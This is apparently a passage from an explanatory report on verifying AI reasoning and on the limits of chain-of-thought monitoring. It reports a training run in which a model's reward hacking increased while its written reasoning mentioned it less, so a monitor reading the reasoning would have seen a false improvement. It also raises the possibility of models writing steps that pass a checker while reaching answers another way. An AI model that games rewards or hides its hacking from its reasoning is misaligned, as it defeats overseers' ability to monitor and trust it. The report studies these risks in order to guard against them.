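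Training can also make the written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts was applied by accident to the model's written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent, but signs of hacking in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

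Unmentioned hacks increased more than the percentages suggest. For every 100 hacks at the start, about 11 went unmentioned. If the 26% increase reflects the number of hacks, there were 126 at the end, and about 46 of them went unmentioned, roughly four times as many. A monitor that relied on the model's own words would have counted about 80 hacks at the end, down from 89, and reported an improvement.

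That penalty was for hacking, not for invalid steps, but rewarding a model's chain of reasoning with a step checker's score could have a similar effect. The model might learn to write steps that pass while reaching its answers in other ways, which would make the reasoning less useful to a monitor. Developers could reduce this risk by scoring only the solution the model writes for its reader and leaving the reasoning before it out of the reward. Some risk may remain, because training on the solution can also change how the model writes its reasoning.

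### What to measure before relying on a verifier

A developer should test whether the verifier can locate errors in solutions of the kind and difficulty it will check in use. Best-of-N results can't replace this test, because the Qwen ORM and PRM did almost equally well at selection but performed very differently on ProcessBench. For proofs, an expert should also read the verifier's objections, because the verifier can reject a flawed proof for the wrong reason.

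Developers should score a verifier separately on flawed solutions that reach the right answer, because an overall score can hide poor results on them. They should report this score alongside the share of sound solutions that the verifier passes.

A fixed set of solutions can't show how a verifier performs under selection, because the solutions don't adapt to the verifier. To test this, the developer can give the generator as many attempts as it will have in use, collect the chains that pass, and have experts read them. If the verifier will supply a training reward, the developer should also run a trial of that training and track an independent measure of success alongside the reward. In the agent experiment, the reward alone would not have shown that the success rate had begun to fall.

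These tests need a lot of flawed chains. A developer would have to see a verifier reject about 1,170 in a row to be 95% confident that it passes no more than 0.26% of them, the limit for 20 independent attempts. ProcessBench has only 521 flawed solutions with right answers, so even a perfect result would not be enough.
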